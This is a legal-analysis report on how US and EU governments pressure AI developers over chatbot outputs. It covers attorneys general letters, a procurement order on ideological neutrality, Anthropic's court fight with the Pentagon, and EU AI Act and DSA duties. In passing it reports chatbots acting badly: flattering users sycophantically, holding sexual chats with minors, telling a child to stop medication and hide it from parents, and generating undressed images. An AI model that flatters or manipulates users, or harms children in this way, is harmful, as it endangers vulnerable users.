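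Outlook Business' *Google Pulls Gemma From AI Studio* reported two possible causes of the removal besides the apparent one, the senator's first letter. Google said that non-developers had been using Gemma to ask factual questions, which it was not meant for. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck had also sued for defamation over false claims about him. A user who wanted Gemma back would have to show that Blackburn's letter caused the removal, rather than the lawsuit or Google's own judgment. The user would also have a weak claim on Jackson's second question, since a false accusation of a crime can be defamation, which the First Amendment does not fully protect.

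### Joint letters from state attorneys general

State attorneys general have made much more explicit threats over chatbots that harm users. In August 2025, 44 of them sent AI companies a letter through the National Association of Attorneys General, after reports that chatbots had held sexual conversations with children. They promised to use all available legal tools but did not propose a specific enforcement action.

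A second letter, which state attorneys general (2025) sent to 13 companies on December 9, 2025, went further. It concerned "sycophantic" outputs, which flatter users or agree with them too readily, and "delusional" ones. The attorneys general cited suicides, a murder-suicide and a chatbot that had told the user of a child's account to stop taking prescribed medication and hide this from their parents. Two Republicans and two Democrats led the group, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025).

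Above all, they warned that "Failing to adequately implement additional safeguards may violate our respective laws." They added that many states' criminal codes might apply and that developers "may be held accountable for the outputs of their GenAI products". They listed 16 changes, including safety tests, permanent on-screen warnings, outside audits and recalls of models that could not be fixed, and asked the companies to commit to them by January 16, 2026.

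On the four factors alone, this letter is more coercive than Missouri's. The senders could bring civil suits in dozens of states, and prosecutors there could bring criminal charges. The senders also named the consequences and set a deadline. Yet most of the letter is probably lawful under Jackson's second question, because a state may punish someone who encourages a particular child to commit suicide or a crime, and it may warn a company that it intends to enforce such a law. Bailey had no comparable law to enforce against ranking a president last.

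The letter's definitions are more troubling. The letter calls an output delusional if it is "either false or likely to mislead the user", or if it makes the model seem human. Many false statements are protected speech, as the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), when it struck down a law against lying about military medals. The definition of sycophancy includes "fueling anger", which could cover a chatbot that agrees with a user who is furious about a war or a tax, or one that helps write an angry speech. If an attorney general threatened a developer over political answers of that kind, the developer would have a claim much like the one against Missouri. The attorneys general could have avoided the problem by limiting their demands to outputs that encourage crimes, self-harm or the sexual exploitation of children.

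### Changes that users cannot see

The doctors in *Murthy* knew that their posts had disappeared, but people who ask a chatbot about presidents do not know what it would have told them a month earlier. By adding a line to the system prompt or fine-tuning the model, a developer can change the answer without leaving a trace in the conversation. Publishing the prompt would reveal the added line but not the fine-tuning.

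Suppose a researcher asked Copilot to rank the presidents 200 times in June 2025 and 200 times in August, and Trump came last in 140 of the June answers but only 20 of the August ones. The drop would fit the timing of Bailey's July 9 letter and would be too large to be chance. But Microsoft might have switched to a newer model in July, decided not to rank politicians, or reacted to bad publicity. To satisfy *Murthy*, the researcher would probably need an internal message linking the change to Missouri. Plaintiffs usually get such messages only after a judge has let the case proceed, and the plaintiffs in *Murthy* lost even though they had obtained a great deal of evidence.

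Developers have their own reasons to make many of the changes officials want. In May 2025, seven months before the attorneys general wrote to it, OpenAI published an account of how one of its models had become too sycophantic. If ChatGPT became less flattering in 2026, the letter would not necessarily be the cause. Facebook's early rules on health misinformation made it similarly difficult to establish causation in *Murthy*.

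The developer knows why it changed the model, and it can sue as the direct target of the pressure. But it may not care enough about one answer to go to court. The Court observed in *Vullo* that an intermediary is often less committed to a message than the speaker is, and therefore gives in more easily. Microsoft, for example, has little reason to risk a state investigation over Copilot's opinion of past presidents. Douek told Platformer that "the formal rule doesn't matter" if companies have political incentives to appease officials.

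Companies sometimes resist government demands. xAI has sued several states over their statutes, and *Vullo* figured in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. But both companies faced a law or a severe penalty rather than just a letter from an official.

### Disclosure and redress

FIRE's proposed Social Media Administrative Reporting Transparency Act, or SMART Act, would require federal officials to publicly disclose their communications with online services, including chatbots, about moderating content. These disclosures would supply several facts the *Murthy* plaintiffs struggled to establish, including which official contacted which company, when, and about what.

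The proposal would work best against private pressure like the alleged meeting at Lloyd's. It would have added little in Missouri, where Bailey announced his letters himself, and as a federal law it would not apply to state officials anyway. FIRE suggests that states pass similar laws. Disclosure would also tell users only that an agency had complained about, say, a chatbot's answers on vaccines, not whether the developer had then changed them. Researchers could partly fill that gap by asking major chatbots the same questions every week and saving the answers.

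In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress prohibit the federal government from coercing AI providers over content and give people a way to seek redress. The prohibition would mostly repeat what *Bantam Books* and *Vullo* already require, but the means of redress could change much more. People can sue state officials for damages under a federal civil rights law, although qualified immunity often defeats these suits, as it did the NRA's. They usually cannot sue federal officials for damages. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), the Supreme Court refused to allow such suits for First Amendment retaliation unless Congress authorizes them.

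A statute that authorized damages would let a developer sue over past coercion without proving that it would happen again. Users would benefit less, because they would still have to connect a changed answer to a particular official, and Congress cannot waive the Constitution's requirement of a concrete injury. Congress could make that connection easier to prove by requiring agencies to keep and disclose their messages to developers, so the two proposals would work better together. Neither appears to have become law as of early December 2026.

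## When the government is the customer

An agency that wants different answers from a chatbot can often get them by writing its requirements into a contract and buying from a company that agrees, without relying on a statute or threats. The First Amendment gives governments much more freedom as buyers than as regulators, but it still limits what they may demand from suppliers and how they may treat those that refuse.

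### The terms of the federal purchasing order

The July 2025 order against "woke AI" sets out two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and indicate uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

The second principle, "ideological neutrality", contains two rules. The first bans slanting answers toward dogmas such as DEI. The second forbids developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs, unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. The order allows for technical limitations and for exceptions for national security systems.

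In a memo of December 11, 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget told agencies how to apply the principles, relying mainly on documents from vendors. For an ordinary purchase, an agency asks the vendor for its acceptable-use policy, a summary of the model's training and limits, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. An agency that wants more assurance can ask about training steps that affect accuracy, the results of bias tests, the settings a customer can change, and any changes a reseller has made. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing procedures.

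The memo also directs agencies to make compliance material to a vendor's eligibility and payment. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly lies about something material to a federal payment can owe triple damages. A vendor that promises neutrality while knowing it trained its model to favor one side therefore risks those damages as well as the loss of the contract.

In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts that other agencies can use, proposed a standard clause for AI. The draft repeated the neutrality principle. It also required vendors to license their systems for any lawful government purpose and prohibited the systems from refusing requests because of a vendor's own policies. The added terms concern what the government may do with a model, not which opinions the model expresses. A demand for "all lawful uses" had just ended the Pentagon's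 relationship with Anthropic.

Rozenshtein thinks vendors can easily satisfy the neutrality principle by making the disclosures the order allows. The order's text supports a narrower reading. It offers disclosure as a way to be transparent about ideological judgments, and only the second neutrality rule requires that transparency. A developer that published a prompt telling its model to favor one party might still violate the first rule. The truth-seeking principle has no disclosure option. But in practice Rozenshtein's more lenient reading may prevail, because an agency that collects mostly documents will have little else to judge.

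### What a government may define

In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld rules that barred family-planning clinics from using a federally funded program to counsel patients about abortion or refer them for one. Doctors argued that the government was suppressing a viewpoint. The Court disagreed, 5–4, reasoning that a government can pay for one activity without paying for its alternative. The clinics could still give abortion advice outside the funded program.

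The Court limited that principle in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (*AOSI*, 2013). Congress had funded groups fighting HIV abroad on the condition that they adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some groups feared that this would drive away the sex workers they were trying to help. Congress had also barred recipients from spending the money to promote prostitution, and nobody challenged that rule. But the Court struck down the required policy, 6–2, because an organization cannot profess a belief while it works on a federal project and drop it the rest of the time, so the condition also controlled what the groups said with their own money.

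Chief Justice John Roberts admitted in *AOSI* that the line is hard to draw, because a government can always describe its program broadly enough to include the condition. Some AI cases would still be easy. The Social Security Administration can buy a chatbot that explains pensions and declines to discuss politics, but it cannot require the vendor to promise that none of its products, including those sold to the public, will promote DEI.

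How well *Rust* fits a purchase also depends on who is speaking through the model. In *Legal Services Corp. v. Velazquez* (2001), the Court struck down a condition that stopped federally funded lawyers for the poor from challenging welfare laws, because those lawyers spoke for their clients and not for the government. An agency that uses a model to draft its own press releases is speaking for itself, so it has a stronger claim to dictate the model's politics than a public university that gives its students a chatbot for their essays.

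A vendor would also have trouble challenging the order's terms as vague. In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), artists challenged a law that required the agency to consider "general standards of decency" in awarding grants. The Court upheld the law, reasoning that imprecise language does less constitutional harm when the government acts as a patron than when it regulates. That reasoning would cover an agency that declines to buy a model because it finds the model ideological. It would be less convincing if the Justice Department sought triple damages from a vendor over the meaning of "ideological dogmas", since the government would then be punishing the company and not just choosing a product.

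### Can a developer keep two models?

Rozenshtein concluded in August 2025 that the order was probably constitutional. He assumes that the First Amendment protects a model's outputs, but he thinks the order is still permissible under *Rust* because the order's principles work as product specifications and apply only to the models the government buys.

He thinks the best objection is practical. If a developer cannot afford to build separate models for the government and the public, a purchasing rule will change the model everyone gets. The government would then be controlling speech outside its program, as it did in *AOSI*.

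Rozenshtein thinks two features of the order weaken this objection. First, the neutrality rule for developers covers only judgments they "intentionally encode", which suggests it targets fine-tuning rather than values a model absorbs from its training data. Developers can fine-tune one base model differently for different customers, though he calls this "not trivial". Second, the order lets vendors comply at least partly through disclosure. Publishing a system prompt takes little effort, and Anthropic and xAI already did so.

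Anthropic's later lawsuit against the Pentagon produced some evidence about separate versions. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company has supplied Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, to the military since March 2025. Claude Gov's usage policy allowed tasks, such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, that Anthropic restricted more tightly for commercial customers. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial model, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem.

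Claude Gov shows only that a large developer can maintain a government version with different refusals, monitoring and contract terms. It may be harder to give two versions different views on contested history or politics and keep each consistent through every update. A small company with one model and a few federal customers might not try to maintain two versions.

Even a developer with good evidence of high costs could lose. The rules in *Rust* required clinics to keep abortion counseling physically and financially separate from the funded project, and the Court upheld them even though separation was expensive. *FCC v. League of Women Voters* (1984) is more helpful to a developer. Congress had barred public broadcasters that took federal grants from airing editorials, even if the grants made up only 1% of a station's income. The Court struck this down, partly because a station could not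 limit the ban to its federally funded work. A developer relying on this case would have to show that it could not separate its models, not merely that it would prefer to avoid the expense.

Rozenshtein qualified his conclusion by warning that the order's good qualities depended on officials following it instead of using procurement "as a cudgel" against companies they considered too left-wing. Seven months later, he filed a brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

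### Suppliers who criticize their customer

Even when a government may decline to buy a product, it can violate the First Amendment by punishing the seller for its opinions. The rule began with public employees. In *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), an Illinois school board fired Marvin Pickering, a teacher, for writing a letter to a newspaper criticizing how the board raised and spent money. The Supreme Court weighed his interest in commenting on public affairs against the board's interest in running its schools efficiently, and ruled for him.

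In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Court extended this balancing test to independent contractors. Keen Umbehr hauled trash for a Kansas county and often criticized its commissioners, who ended his contract. The Court held, 7–2, that he could sue for retaliation. A government can defend such a suit by proving that it would have ended the contract anyway, or that its needs as a customer outweighed the contractor's interest in speaking.

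The Court did not decide whether a company bidding for its first contract has the same protection as a contractor with an existing relationship with the government. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals has allowed a retaliation claim over contracts that a county refused to award. An AI company that lost a bid because its chief executive had criticized the president could rely on that decision in western states, but its claim would be less certain elsewhere.

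### "All lawful uses"

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about what the military could do with Claude, and Anthropic criticized the government's position in public. The dispute did not involve a value mandate, since nobody ordered Claude to express or avoid an opinion, but it led to two rulings on how far the government may go against an AI supplier that rejects its terms.

U.S. defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. The usage policy for military work always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see how the military used its models and had no technical means of enforcing the policy.

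That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and make Claude available to the military "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

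The argument became public in January 2026, when Amodei published an essay calling for limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. That month Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department now calls itself the Department of War, ordered officials to include "any lawful use" language in every AI contract. On February 24 he met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act.

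On February 26 Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. The next afternoon President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with it. The formal designation followed on March 3.

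### The threat to compel supply

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept and prioritize contracts needed for national defense. Hegseth threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security and make it provide Claude without the restrictions. He chose the supply chain designation instead, so no court has ruled on whether the act would have allowed this.

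Anthropic would have had a good argument that it did not. Commerce Department rules ordinarily let a supplier reject a priority order from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, or an order for something it does not supply. Anthropic could have argued that its two limits were regular terms, and that it had never offered a version without them. The government might have answered that usage limits are not terms of sale in this sense, or that the Commerce Department can direct a supplier to accept an order anyway.

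The constitutional problem would have depended on what the government wanted changed. An order to sell Claude without two contract clauses would have compelled a sale, while an order to retrain Claude to perform surveillance tasks without hesitation would have come closer to forcing the company to create something it objects to. Özden's argument from *303 Creative* would apply to the retraining order.

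### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Hegseth relied on two statutes. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from a technology trade association that backed Anthropic, explains that challenges under the 2018 Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act must go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. Anthropic challenged the rest in a federal trial court in California, where Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27, 2026. The D.C. Circuit ruled on September 25.

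| | Judge Lin, California | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Measures under review | Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the designation under an older military purchasing law | The exclusion under the 2018 act |
| Was Anthropic's advocacy protected speech? | Yes | Yes |
| Did the government act against the company's interests? | Yes | Yes |
| What caused the action? | Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
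| Was Anthropic a supply chain risk under the statute? | No | Yes |

The government argued in California that speech connected with contract negotiations has no First Amendment protection. Judge Lin rejected that argument, citing *Vullo* and *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018). In *Janus*, the Supreme Court treated a union's wage bargaining with a state as a matter of great public concern. Judge Lin reasoned that Amodei was discussing the limits on a government's use of powerful AI, not just one company's contract.

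She then asked whether that speech was a substantial reason for the sanctions. Her main evidence was a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, the only analysis behind the designation. Michael wrote that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and rose further when it began acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Nobody at the Pentagon had mentioned a supply chain risk before the dispute became public, and the sanctions came one day after Amodei's statement.

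The burden then moved to the government to prove that it would have taken the same steps if Anthropic had kept quiet about its refusal. Judge Lin found that the government had not proved this. The two restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance. On March 4, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract, which suggests that he did not consider the company a likely saboteur.

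Judge Lin also held that the *Pickering* balancing test did not apply. Courts use that test when a government ends a contract or refuses to award one. Trump and Hegseth had gone further by barring the company from all federal work and telling defense contractors to stop dealing with it even on private business. In her view, the government was using its power over the public rather than acting as a customer. The government's lawyer conceded that actions other than keeping or ending a contract fall outside *Pickering*.

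In case a higher court disagreed, she also applied the balancing test and reached the same result. A ban covering the housing finance agency could not reasonably protect military systems from sabotage. At the hearing, she had asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. Its lawyer was reluctant to answer yes or no.

The D.C. Circuit used much the same definition of retaliation but disagreed about the cause. In the passages of his opinion that Reason reproduced, Judge Gregory Katsas pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding and had still received the $200 million agreement. Negotiations continued after Amodei's January essay, and the Pentagon acted "only when the negotiations broke down". Katsas gave little weight to Hegseth's remarks about "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "Silicon Valley ideology", because Hegseth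 complained at length in the same post that Anthropic would not give the military full access.

### Which account of the cause is better

The timing of the sanctions fits both accounts. In his February 26 statement, Amodei refused to accept a contract term and also publicly criticized the Pentagon, so the sanctions the next day could have been a response to either.

Katsas's strongest point is that the Pentagon had tolerated years of advocacy, but most of that advocacy was about AI in general. An official who ignores an essay on democracy and autonomous weapons may still resent a company that criticizes him by name during a negotiation. Judge Lin's strongest evidence is Michael's memo, since an agency that considered only the contract term would not have needed to mention the press. But the memo lists the contract term first, so it supports a finding of mixed motives better than one that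 speech was the only cause.

When the government has mixed motives, the outcome depends heavily on who has to prove what the government would have done without the speech. Judge Lin put that burden on the government once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial reason for the government's actions. The D.C. Circuit majority saw no causal connection, so the government had nothing to rebut.

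The breadth of the sanctions explains some of the disagreement. Anthropic's refusal of a military contract term is a plausible reason to remove Claude from military systems, which was all the D.C. Circuit had to consider. It is a poor reason to stop a weapons manufacturer from using Claude in its payroll department, and the government conceded that no statute authorized that part of Hegseth's order. But both courts also reviewed exclusions from the Pentagon's supply chain that Hegseth adopted on the same day for the same reasons, and their rulings on those exclusions conflict.

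Critics of the California decision focus on what the military needs. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank allied with the administration, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor reserves control over lawful military uses. That is a sound reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which Lin agreed it was free to do, but it does not explain why other agencies had to drop the vendor too.

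Judge Lin also found a due process violation, because the government had labeled Anthropic an adversary and barred it from federal work without warning. A chance to respond would have let Anthropic correct an assumption in Michael's memo, that it could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The undisputed evidence showed that the company cannot access its models after it delivers them. A vendor accused of encoding an ideology would need a similar chance to respond, since its training records might show that nobody intended the slant.

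### The meaning of "supply chain risk"

The older statute, at issue in the California case, defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Judge Lin held that this describes covert attacks, not a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. The 2018 act refers instead to "any person" who may "otherwise manipulate" a product.

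According to CCIA, the D.C. Circuit majority read "manipulate" neutrally, to mean skillfully arranging or controlling something. It therefore asked "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who use deception, so the act did not cover Anthropic. Clearinghouse reports the opposite in its summary of the case, saying she thought Anthropic did meet the definition. At the May hearing, she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

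Henderson did not reach the First Amendment question, because in her view the statute did not authorize the exclusion. Her dissent therefore supports neither account of the cause.

In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own records describe the threats it had in mind. The point matters well beyond the Pentagon because the U.S. Code's *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks* gives this power to the head of any executive agency, who must ordinarily find a significant supply chain risk and give notice first.

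An agency might try to use the majority's reading to enforce a value mandate. Suppose the Education Department bought a model that refused to write lesson plans taking the administration's side on a disputed subject. If motive is irrelevant, the department could argue that the developer had "manipulated" the product by training it to refuse. The department would still have to show a significant risk to the kind of system the act covers, and a court might be reluctant to treat an unwanted opinion as such a risk. But the developer could no longer defend itself just by showing that it had no hostile intent.

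### What neither court decided

Both courts protected advocacy by Amodei and his company, but neither decided whether the First Amendment protects a developer's choices about its model. Anthropic had also argued that the government discriminated against it because of the content and viewpoint of its speech, but Judge Lin did not rule on that claim.

It is unsettled whether training a model to express values is protected expression, and the answer could determine how the D.C. Circuit's reasoning applies to a value mandate. Katsas separated Anthropic's speech from its refusal of a contract term and treated only the speech as protected. That distinction is easier to maintain for a term about how the military may use software than for one about the values a model expresses. An agency might, for example, demand a model that defends the president's tariffs, and the developer might refuse to train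 one. If such training is protected expression, so is the refusal, and the agency cannot defeat a retaliation claim by proving that it acted because of the refusal.

In its California filings, the government expressed concern that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model to reflect "its moral and policy judgments", regardless of what its contract allowed. Judge Lin used that statement to show that accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have protected the company. She did not have to decide whether building those judgments into a model was speech.

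A developer in the tariff case might do better under *AOSI* than with a retaliation claim, because it would not have to prove why officials acted. It would have to show that the government had imposed a condition on speech outside the contract. A rule barring the agency's vendors from using the developer's products for any purpose would probably qualify, but a refusal to buy the model would not.

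### Rehearing and appeal

Anthropic won its broader case but remained excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain, because Judge Lin's judgment does not cover the exclusion under the 2018 act. The D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend that exclusion in April, reasoning that the financial harm to one company was "relatively contained" compared with the risk of judges managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict.

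On October 13, 2026, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same panel or the full court. Its petition argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with Judge Lin's decision, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

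In California, the government appealed Judge Lin's March 26 preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit. Both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. If the two appeals courts disagree about what caused the sanctions, the Supreme Court would have a reason to take up the dispute. But if the full D.C. Circuit agrees with Henderson about the statute, it can overturn the exclusion without deciding whether Anthropic's speech played any part in it.

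## The European Union: risk duties limited by freedom of expression

European Union law requires companies to control certain risks, such as manipulation and the spread of illegal content, and some of those risks depend on what an AI model tells people. It does not list political views that models must express or avoid. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights both limit the duties to control risks. Under both, judges have more room than American judges do to accept a law that promotes a balance of opinion.

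### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI according to the harm it could do. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images, but none that concerns political opinions.

Article 5's ban on harmful manipulation comes closest. It covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that these conditions are cumulative, so an authority has to prove all of them. The explanatory text in the European Commission's *Recital 29* gives serious effects on physical health, psychological health or financial interests as examples of significant harm.

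A chatbot that openly argues for lower immigration would not violate this ban, because it hides nothing. The ban probably would cover a companion chatbot that pretended to love a lonely user so that he would give his savings to a political party. A model that its developer has secretly trained to favor one party is harder to classify. The developer has deceived users, and some of them may vote differently, but a changed vote isn't an injury to anyone's health or finances. The examples in the recital are not exhaustive, so a regulator could still try to bring a case.

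Article 50's transparency rules require providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system, and to mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. Businesses that publish deepfakes must label them, but the label on an obviously satirical or artistic work must not spoil the audience's enjoyment. That exception avoids the problem with California's label in *Kohls v. Bonta*. Businesses must also label AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. This rule does not cover a private citizen who uses a chatbot to write a letter to the editor.

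Article 55 applies to the largest general-purpose models. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The developer must test the model, assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The legal definition of systemic risk, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, includes negative effects on fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". The risk must also be specific to the model's most advanced capabilities, so the definition may not cover a politically slanted model.

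A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, narrows the duty in practice. It lists four risks that developers should analyze in every case: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation, which it defines as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behavior by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. Under the code, developers should also consider discriminatory bias and disregard for fundamental rights when they look for sources of risk, which is the closest it comes to prescribing values. It does not prescribe an answer to any political question, and developers write their own criteria for when a risk is acceptable.

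The code is voluntary. Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signing helps a developer show that it complies with the act, but does not create a legal presumption that it does. A developer that does not sign has the same duties and must show compliance by other means.

### What authorities can enforce in December 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems because the technical standards were late, and it banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The dates below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) lists the maximum fines for the two duties that began on December 2, each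 the higher of a fixed sum and a share of the company's worldwide turnover.

| Duty | Applies from | Position on December 5, 2026 | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harmful manipulation | February 2, 2025 | Enforceable | €35 million or 7% |
| No nonconsensual sexual images or child abuse material | December 2, 2026 | Enforceable | €35 million or 7% |
| Telling users about AI and labeling deepfakes | August 2, 2026 | Enforceable | €15 million or 3% |
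| Machine-readable marking | August 2, 2026; December 2 for systems already on sale by August | Enforceable | €15 million or 3% |
| Controlling systemic risks from the largest models | August 2, 2025 | Commission has had power to fine since August 2, 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | December 2, 2027 | Not yet applicable | None yet |

Developers have until August 2027 to make models they released before August 2025 comply with the rules for general-purpose models. The high-risk category will also include systems intended to influence an election or how people vote. This would cover a campaign's persuasion chatbot but not a general assistant that happens to discuss candidates.

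### The Digital Services Act and civic discourse

The Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 comes closer to regulating what people read about politics. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks of their services every year and take reasonable, proportionate and effective steps to reduce them. The risks listed in Article 34 include illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, and negative effects on elections, public health, people's well-being and "civic discourse", which the act does not define.

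These duties now apply to ChatGPT's search function. On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, the first such designation for an AI chatbot. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that 159.1 million people use the search function. OpenAI had until the end of November to comply (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). The company therefore has to consider how ChatGPT's search answers could affect elections. The risk and the remedy are obvious if ChatGPT gives voters the wrong polling date, but if its summaries of migration policy lean toward one party, the Commission would first have to decide what a fair summary looks like. That decision is as open to dispute in the EU as in the United States.

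The European Commission's main case about a chatbot began after X let users ask Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced the proceedings on January 26. The Commission is investigating whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to well-being, and whether X should have sent it a special risk report before adding Grok's features to the platform. The case does not involve political opinions, and the announcement does not list civic discourse among the Grok risks.

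*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that none of X's three annual risk reports mentions Grok. One of them classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle, a legal scholar, argues that X was required to cover Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. If X were right to leave Grok out, a platform could avoid the duty by treating its chatbot as a separate product. The Commission had not decided the case by December 3, 2026.

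The Commission has used the same duties against lawful material. On November 6, 2026, it preliminarily found that TikTok's "For You" feed had drawn users into streams of videos about sadness, isolation and body image. A video about loneliness is legal. The Commission objected to a feed that keeps serving more such videos to someone who watches one, and an official described the target as "a business model", according to Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*. The Commission could make a similar case against a chatbot that endlessly confirmed a user's despair. It would have more difficulty objecting to a chatbot's views on taxes, because it could not describe the problem without taking a side.

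### How European courts test a limit on speech

The European Convention on Human Rights binds 46 countries, including every EU member state, and the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg interprets it. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights binds the EU's institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. The Court of Justice of the European Union in Luxembourg interprets the Charter and must give freedom of expression at least as much protection as the Convention does.

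Article 10 of the Convention and Article 11 of the Charter expressly protect the freedom to receive information as well as to impart it. A European court can therefore start from the user's right to read a chatbot's answer, a right that American lawyers have to derive from cases such as *Lamont*. The court may never need to decide whether the answer is also the developer's speech.

European judges do not choose between strict and intermediate scrutiny. They ask the same questions about every restriction:

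- Does a law authorize it, in terms clear enough for people to foresee the consequences?
- Does it pursue a legitimate aim, such as public safety or the rights of others?
- Is it necessary, or would a milder measure work as well?
- Is the benefit proportionate to the loss of freedom?

The Charter adds that a restriction must respect the essence of the right, meaning that it can't deprive the right of its substance. Judges apply these questions most strictly to limits on political speech and give states more freedom to restrict advertising.

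A law can restrict speech even if a private company removes the content. In *Poland v. Parliament and Council* (2022), Poland challenged an EU copyright rule that in practice made large platforms filter users' uploads. The Court of Justice held that the EU legislature was responsible for the resulting limit on users' expression. It upheld the rule because the legislature had included safeguards, including a requirement that lawful uploads remain available. A filter that could not adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful material would have violated the Charter. A developer could use this reasoning to challenge a risk duty that it can meet only by making its model refuse lawful questions.

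### The ban on sexual deepfakes, step by step

The ban that took effect on December 2 is a good example because the legislature explained in the Omnibus why it considered the ban compatible with the Charter. No court has reviewed that explanation.

The ban stops companies from selling some image generators and users from making some pictures, a few of which might be satire. The legislature accepted that this interferes with freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business.

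The ban is set out in a regulation that describes the prohibited images in detail. It covers realistic images that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. The wording is less definite about general-purpose image generators. A provider whose system isn't meant for such images breaks the law only if the system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them and lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The European Parliament and Council gave examples of safeguards, including refusal training, content filters and systems for detecting abuse, and tied adequacy to the state of the art. A company that offers its system through a website can apply that standard, but a developer that publishes its model's weights will be less sure how to meet it, since it cannot control what people do with their own copies.

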